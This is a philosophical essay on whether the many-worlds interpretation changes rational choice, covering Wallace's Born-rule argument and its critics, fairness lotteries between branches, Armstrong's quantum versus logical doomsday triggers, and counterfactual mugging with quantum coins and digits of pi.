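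In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, Wallace answers that such concerns can change an agent's utilities without changing the Born weights. Suppose a holiday gives most of an agent's successors a few days on a beach but kills one in a plane crash. The crash has a weight of one in a million and a utility of −100,000, the beach has a utility of 1, and staying at home has a utility of 0, so the trip has an expected utility of about 0.9. Someone who comes to believe in branching may decide that a death that is sure to occur in some branch is far worse than one that almost certainly won't occur, and lower its utility to −2,000,000. The trip then has an expected utility of about −1, so they stay at home. Wallace says he isn't inclined to make this change himself.

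He keeps the formula but concedes part of Price's case, because if the agent changes their utilities in this way, believing in many worlds does change what they should do.

### An agent who wants equal successors

Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, describes an agent called the Egalitarian, who values every dollar equally but wants his successors to fare as equally as possible. When two measurements each have two equally weighted branches, he prefers the one that pays $2 and $3 to the one that pays $1 and $4. Both average $2.50, so an agent who valued dollars the same way but followed the Born rule would be indifferent.

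Changing the utilities can reproduce this choice. If the utility of money is its square root, the first measurement has an average utility of about 1.57 and the second 1.50. But no utility function on which more money is better can explain why someone would turn down the free 6/7 chance of $100. Someone who turns it down cares about the gaps between successors, not just how much each one has.

Preferences about gaps between successors can conflict with diachronic consistency, Wallace's axiom that an agent must go along with what the successors on every branch would prefer. Suppose the Egalitarian would give up some money for equality. One successor can choose between $2 and $3, and the other will get $1 either way. The first successor prefers $3, but the Egalitarian may want that successor to take $2 because it leaves a smaller gap.

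Finkelstein compares the Egalitarian to a grandparent who wants all the grandchildren to fare equally, while each parent cares only about their own child. He adds that someone who follows the Born rule also cares about something their successors don't, since people neither know nor care about the weight of the branch they are on. But the cases aren't quite alike, because the Born-rule follower's successors have no reason to undo choices based on the earlier weights, even if they don't care about those weights, whereas the Egalitarian's successor does want the extra dollar.

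Finkelstein has a better point about how often such conflicts arise. Wallace defended his axiom by arguing that agents could not act if conflicts arose at every branching. Finkelstein replies that people branch far more often than they make decisions, so an agent who cares about gaps might rarely face a real conflict and could still carry out most plans.

Opinion on Wallace's proof remains divided. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) cites seven works that find the approach promising and seven by critics, including Price, who remain unconvinced.

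### One dose for two patients

Papineau and Rowe agree with Wallace about the Born weights, but argue in *The MWI and Distributive Justice* that the existence of many worlds should still change some choices. In their example, Ann and Bill have a painful disease that lasts a year. Ann suffers 6 units of pain a week and Bill suffers 4. Each week there is one dose of a drug that frees one of them from pain for that week.

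Giving Ann every dose relieves the most pain, 52 × 6 = 312 units. But this seems unfair to Bill, who never gets any relief. Papineau and Rowe assume that the best compromise is to give Ann the drug in 60% of the weeks and Bill in 40%, and that the added fairness is worth 100 units:

| Policy | Pain relieved | Value of fairness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann every week | 312 | 0 | 312 |
| Ann 60% of weeks, Bill 40% | 270.4 | 100 | 370.4 |

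Now suppose the disease lasts one week and there is only one dose. Giving it to Ann relieves 6 units of pain, and giving it to Bill relieves 4. A lottery that gives Ann a 60% chance and Bill a 40% chance relieves 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 units on average. Papineau and Rowe think that in a single world nothing makes up for the lost 0.8 units. A chance of the drug doesn't help Bill unless he wins. When two people have equal claims, a lottery at least prevents favoritism, but Ann's greater need is already a proper reason to choose her. So they could accept the coin toss in Diamond's example because it prevents favoritism, but not because a chance is worth having in itself.

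If many worlds is true and the lottery uses a quantum measurement, Ann's successors get the drug on branches with 60% of the weight and Bill's successors get it on the other 40%. The weighted average is still 5.2, but both patients have successors who are free of pain. Papineau and Rowe compare this to sharing the doses over a year. If the fairness is worth more than 0.8 units, the doctor should hold the lottery. In the yearly case, fairness was worth 100 units over 52 weeks, or about 1.9 per week. At that rate, the lottery would score about 7.1, compared with 6 without it. Papineau and Rowe accept that fairness won't always outweigh the lost relief.

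A score of 7.1 doesn't fit the usual expected utility calculation. Giving the dose to Ann scores 6 and giving it to Bill scores 4, and no weighted average of 6 and 4 can exceed 6. Like Diamond's government, the doctor violates independence, unless the utility on each branch reflects the other patient's relief on another branch. Wallace could describe the outcomes that way, but then the value of what happens on one branch would depend on what happens on another, which the classic defence of independence excluded.

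The doctor must also stick to the result. On a branch where Bill wins, Ann is still in greater pain and the doctor still has the dose. Giving it to Ann would relieve 6 units instead of 4 and wouldn't affect anyone on the other branches. But if the doctor's successors all reason like this, Ann gets the dose on every branch and the plan is no longer fair. They have a better reason to keep to the plan than they would in a single world, since abandoning it would leave Bill without relief on any branch.

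But the comparison with the year-long case has a weakness. During the year, the same Bill who suffers in some weeks is free of pain in others, and he remembers the relief. On the branches where Ann wins, Bill's successor never feels the relief that his counterpart gets on other branches, and hearing about it may comfort him no more than hearing that he had a 40% chance. The argument therefore depends on treating Bill's successors as parts of one life when we judge fairness between him and Ann. If we treat them as different people, the lottery still leaves one patient in pain on every branch, and it relieves less pain on average.

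### What would settle the disagreement

Price and Wallace disagree about what to value in a branching universe, so confirming many worlds would not settle the question. It could help to ask whether inequality matters between populations that exist but can never affect each other, such as the inhabitants of two very distant planets. If it does, inequality between branches seems to matter too. Otherwise, defenders of expected utility can replace the old defence of independence with the claim that outcomes can't affect each other's value without some contact between them.

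Wallace would have a stronger case if he could show that even rare conflicts between an agent and their successors make it impossible to act on a plan. Price admits that his suggestions for ranking whole sets of branches fall far short of a unified policy. A definite rule would strengthen his case, because without one nobody can work out how often an agent who followed it would conflict with their successors.

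## Whether it matters if the coin is quantum or mathematical

Papineau and Rowe's doctor had to use a quantum measurement to choose between Ann and Bill. If the doctor had used an unknown digit of pi instead, the same patient would have received the dose on every branch. The doctor would have been just as uncertain, so comparing the two kinds of coin helps to show which arguments depend on other branches.

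### The same bet on two coins

Suppose someone can take either $40 for certain or a bet that pays $100 or nothing. In one version, the bet pays if a quantum measurement with two equally weighted results comes out "up". In the other, it pays if some distant digit of pi is even, and the bettor has no time to compute it. The digit is the same in every branch, though a commenter on Manfred's *utility functions and quantum mechanics* (2012) notes that a tiny fraction of observers will see the wrong result.

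The readings of expected utility disagree about what the 1/2 measures:

| Reading | Quantum coin | Digit of pi |
|---|---|---|
| One actual outcome | credence in "up" | credence in "even" |
| Wallace's many worlds | Born weight of the "up" branches | credence in "even" |
| Greaves's caring measure | care for the successors who see "up" | credence in "even" |
| Garrabrant's caring view | care for the futures with "up" | ordinary probability, as for all of logic |
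| Peters's growth rate | share of "up" in a long series | share of even digits in a long series |

For small sums, the bet is better on every reading, because half of $100 is more than $40. A more cautious bettor, whose utility is the square root of their winnings, values the $40 at 6.32 and a bet on either coin at 0.5 × 10 = 5, so they refuse both bets. The type of coin makes no difference, because each reading assigns a utility to what one person gets on one branch and weights it by 1/2 for both coins.

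In a podcast conversation that *Inequality Penalty* quotes, Buchak asked the physicist Sean Carroll, who defends many worlds, to imagine a hundred possible future Seans. He could give each of them $1 million, or give 98 of them $1 million, one $20 million and one nothing. She thought he could weight their interests as he liked, since only one of them would be actual. Carroll realised that on his view they might all be actual, and said this could be life-changing. He later decided that the analysis was exactly the same whether one or all of them were actual.

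*Inequality Penalty* claims that risk aversion alone makes a person's decisions depend on whether many worlds is true. The cautious bettor is a counterexample. A person will treat the two coins differently only if they care about how results are spread across branches.

### An altruist who adds up the branches

An altruist might add up the benefit on all branches, weighted by their Born weights, and value the universe at the square root of the total. She can provide 40 units on every branch or take a bet that provides either 100 units or nothing.

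| Option | Weighted total | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the quantum coin | 50 for certain | √50 ≈ 7.07 |
| Sure benefit | 40 for certain | √40 ≈ 6.32 |
| Bet on the digit | 100 or 0, with credence 1/2 in each | 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5 |

She prefers the quantum bet to the sure 40 units, and the sure 40 units to the bet on the digit. If a quantum device first picked which remote digit to use, about half the branches by weight would get an even digit, and she would value that bet at 7.07 too.

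No utilities for the outcomes of single branches fit these choices. Both bets give 100 or 0, each with a weight or credence of 1/2, so the first choice requires 0.5u(100) + 0.5u(0) to be more than u(40), and the second requires it to be less. Buchak's rule can't fit the choices either, since it also values the two bets equally.

The altruist violates the independence axiom when a quantum coin mixes her options. Suppose the coin gives her the digit bet on half the branches and 40 units on the other half. The weighted total is 70 if the digit is even and 20 if it is odd, so she values the mixture at 0.5 × √70 + 0.5 × √20, or about 6.42. She therefore prefers the mixture to 40 units on every branch, because the 40 units on half the branches limit the possible loss, although she prefers 40 units to the digit bet on its own.

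Wallace's axioms exclude her, but which one she violates depends on her successors. Suppose the successor with the digit bet can exchange it for 40 units. If that successor considers only her own branch, as the Egalitarian's successor does, she will make the exchange, which violates diachronic consistency. If she still counts the other branches, she will keep the bet, which violates state supervenience. *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* explains that this axiom requires preferences to depend only on the state in which an act leaves the agent's own branch.

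If we treat each whole branching universe as a single outcome, however, the altruist is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. She knows which universe the quantum bet will produce, so for her it isn't a gamble. The digit bet is a lottery between a universe with 100 units on every branch and a universe with none, so she multiplies each universe's utility by her credence in it and adds the results. If a second unknown digit, rather than the quantum coin, decides between the digit bet and the 40 units, the mixture is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6.32, or about 5.66. This is less than 6.32, so she prefers the sure 40 units, as independence requires.

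Price noticed that an agent who cares about the whole wave function can still be uncertain, but only in the classical way. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) restates his point and adds that preferences about the overall branching structure would make no sense in a classical world. If there is only one world, the altruist has no spread of branches to value, so the quantum bet is worth 5 to her, the same as the digit bet. If she is unsure whether there are many worlds, she should take the quantum bet when her credence that there are is above about 0.64, since 0.64 × 7.07 + 0.36 × 5 is roughly 6.32.

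Her preference for quantum coins nearly disappears when the stakes are a small share of everything she cares about. Suppose the universe already contains 10,000 units of benefit. The quantum bet then brings its value to 100.2497, the digit bet to 100.2494 and the sure benefit to 100.1998, so she prefers either bet to the sure benefit.

### Two triggers for a doomsday machine

Armstrong (2013), in *quantum versus logical bombs*, imagines that a madwoman has connected a doomsday machine to a computer that will calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. If the digit is 0, nothing happens. Otherwise, everyone dies instantly and painlessly. For €5 you can install a quantum trigger instead, in which case humanity survives on branches with a tenth of the total weight.

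If a mathematical digit is the trigger, humanity survives on every branch or on none, whereas with a quantum trigger it is certain to survive on some. A strict total utilitarian who treats Born weight like probability is indifferent between the two, and would accept €5 to replace a quantum trigger with a mathematical one. Armstrong thinks most people would pay for the quantum trigger, because risking the loss of everyone seems much worse than a reduction in weight that nobody could detect.

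He then asks whether they would still choose the quantum trigger if it spared only 1/20 of the weight, or 1/10,000. If humanity's survival on every branch has a value of 1, the digit trigger is worth 0.1 to the square-root altruist, and a quantum trigger that spares a weight of w is worth √w. She is indifferent when w is 1/100, so she would choose the quantum trigger at 1/20 but not at 1/10,000. Someone who only cares that humanity survives on some branch would choose the quantum trigger at any weight above zero.

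One commenter objected that Armstrong had assumed this kind of curved utility without arguing for it, and that people have little practice comparing multiverses. Armstrong agreed that the argument needed the assumption. One reason he gave for it was that the branches contain many almost identical people, so losing some of them might matter less. Another commenter compared the quantum trigger to the certain destruction of nine out of ten inhabited planets, and the digit to a 9/10 chance of losing all ten. The comparison is fairly good, but planets, unlike branches, can communicate, so losing nine would also change life on the tenth.

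Others pointed out that humanity will survive anyway on the branches where nobody built the machine. If there are many such branches, the machine threatens only a small part of the total, and the reason to pay for the quantum trigger mostly disappears. The thought experiment works best if the machine can destroy every branch.

A more general complaint was that something has "gone terribly wrong" if ethics depends on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, since the interpretations make the same predictions. Someone replied that we can care about a colony ship after it has traveled too far away for us ever to observe it. Collapse theories and many worlds also differ on whether very large objects can be in superpositions, which experiments could in principle test. It doesn't seem strange for people's choices to depend on how many people exist.

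Vladimir Nesov, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, takes the opposite view to Armstrong. *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience* quotes a comment in which he calls many worlds "morally uninteresting" unless one is doing nontrivial quantum computation. He says that no term in an expected utility calculation corresponds to the thought that everyone survives in one of the worlds. He is right if utilities belong to single branches, but the altruist's calculation does include such a term, because she values the total across branches.

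Manfred offers a physical reason for leaving out independence. Linearly polarized light is an equal combination of left-handed and right-handed circular polarization, but it behaves differently from both. Someone could be indifferent between the two circular kinds and still prefer either to the combination, which would violate independence. This is possible because the components of a photon's state can interfere. Decoherence prevents such interference between noticeably different versions of a person, so Manfred thinks independence is reasonable for people.

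That explains why people can usually ignore other versions of themselves when making plans, but someone could still, like Elga's student, want to study different subjects on different branches.

The choice of trigger may also matter to someone who cares only about themselves. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, Tegmark and some other believers in many worlds hold that people should always expect to find themselves on a branch where they survive. On that view, a selfish person has a strong reason to prefer the quantum trigger, because with the mathematical trigger a nonzero digit would leave no branch where they survive. Carroll, Papineau and Wallace reject the view and treat the risk as they would in a single chancy world.

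### Paying after the coin has landed

In these cases the chooser acts before learning the result. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), the chooser already knows it. That paper is the source of the earlier example, in which a predictor asks for $100 on tails and pays $10,000 on heads to people who would have paid. The predictor, Omega, is perfectly honest. You learn about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, and you will never meet Omega again.

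Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

while being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply costs you $100.

The main argument for paying is that you would have committed yourself to it if you could, for example by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused. According to LessWrong's overview of counterfactual mugging, people generally agree that you should make such a commitment if you have the chance, and disagree only about what to do if you haven't made one. Under updateless decision theory, you should pay anyway. According to the overview, you should refuse under both causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, and evidential decision theory, which considers what an action is evidence for.

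Those who refuse to pay can say that wishing you had made a promise is not the same as having made one. They can also point to No-mega, one commenter's name for a different predictor that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. With Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying is worthwhile only if p, the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, is below about 33%, because 4,950 × (1 − p) must exceed 10,000 × p. The usual reply is that Omega has actually appeared and No-mega hasn't. But this relies on something you learned after the policy was supposed to be fixed, so a defender of paying has to explain why Omega's appearance counts and the tails result doesn't.

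In a symmetric version, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. People who pay always end up $9,900 ahead, and people who refuse get nothing. So ignoring what you would have done on the other result can leave you with less money. The symmetric version is weaker support for paying in Nesov's original case, where the person who pays gets nothing back.

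Nesov added a postscript that removes the other branch almost entirely. He asks us to assume that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way on nearly all branches by weight. If we put a quantum coin back, people on half the branches really do receive $10,000 when you pay. We can then compare three kinds of chooser, each of whom learns the result before Omega asks for the money:

| What the chooser goes by | Quantum coin | Deterministic coin | Digit of pi |
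|---|---|---|---|
| Their own future from now on | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| The total on all branches | pay | refuse | refuse |
| The policy that looked best before the result | pay | pay | pay |

Whether the other branch is real matters only in the second row. With a quantum coin, the chooser in that row gives up a weighted $50 and gains a weighted $5,000, so the total rises by $4,950 for certain. Accepting Greaves's caring measure doesn't by itself place someone in this row, because the measure applies to a person's later selves, and the winner on the heads branch is not a later self of the person on the tails branch.

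*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the two 0.5s in the argument for paying come from. With a quantum coin, they can be Born weights, which are still 1/2 after everyone has seen the result. With a deterministic coin, they are credences that the person paying no longer has, so continuing to use them requires a justification.

### When the other result was impossible

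In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Omega says that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8, and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would have given it $100 for an even digit. The argument for paying is the same as before, since someone who didn't know the digit would have a credence of about 1/2 that it was odd. But nobody receives the $10,000 on any branch, or in any of Lewis's possible worlds.

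It is also harder to say what Omega is predicting. Suppose Omega instead uses the next digit, which is 5, and has to decide whether to reward you. It needs to know what you would have done if the digit had been even. Nesov suggests that Omega takes your decision procedure, finds the step that works out whether the digit is odd, replaces the answer "yes" with "no", and checks whether the altered procedure results in payment.

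A commenter asked how this would work if the bet were about whether 1 is even. They argued that no objective fact determines what you would do if a mathematical truth were false, so the result depends on how Omega alters your reasoning. But the question of what you would do if someone *told* you the digit was even is well defined. Nesov answered that a remote digit has little connection with the rest of what you know, so it is easy to change without affecting much else. Changing whether 1 is even would affect far more of your reasoning, but he thought the same idea should apply.

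A comment on *should logical probabilities be updateless too* raises a related problem. Suppose you check the digit yourself before you pay. If it is odd, a correct check can't show that it is even, so the question of what you would have done after seeing an even result has no answer. If you don't check, Omega can find out what you would do by lying to you.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) presents the strongest case for paying and its most awkward consequence. An AI that can't compute the millionth digit of pi writes a more powerful program to act for it, and must decide now whether that program will pay Omega. This is the same as deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI should make the program pay. The program may then hand over the money even though the digit being even is as obvious to it as 2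 + 2 = 4. If the AI should follow the same policy itself, it must keep using its old credences about mathematics however much it learns.

Anyone who pays in this case must be acting on the value of the policy, because no winner exists anywhere to benefit. The same reason would lead them to pay with a quantum coin, so they don't need the other branch to be real. Someone who pays with the quantum coin but refuses with the digit may well be paying for the sake of people on other branches, though they may only doubt that Omega's question about the digit has an answer. Asking them about a deterministic physical coin could show which, because the question is clear in that case but there is almost no other branch.

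Evidence about physics could change what the second kind of chooser does. If experimenters kept finding superpositions in ever larger objects, collapse theories would become less plausible, and the square-root altruist's credence in many worlds might rise above 0.64. She would also need to know how much benefit exists on other branches. But no experiment can show whether she should value the square root of the total or the total itself. For the mathematical mugging, we lack a theory that gives a single answer to what a person would do if a digit of pi were different, without relying on how the predictor chooses to alter the person's reasoning.
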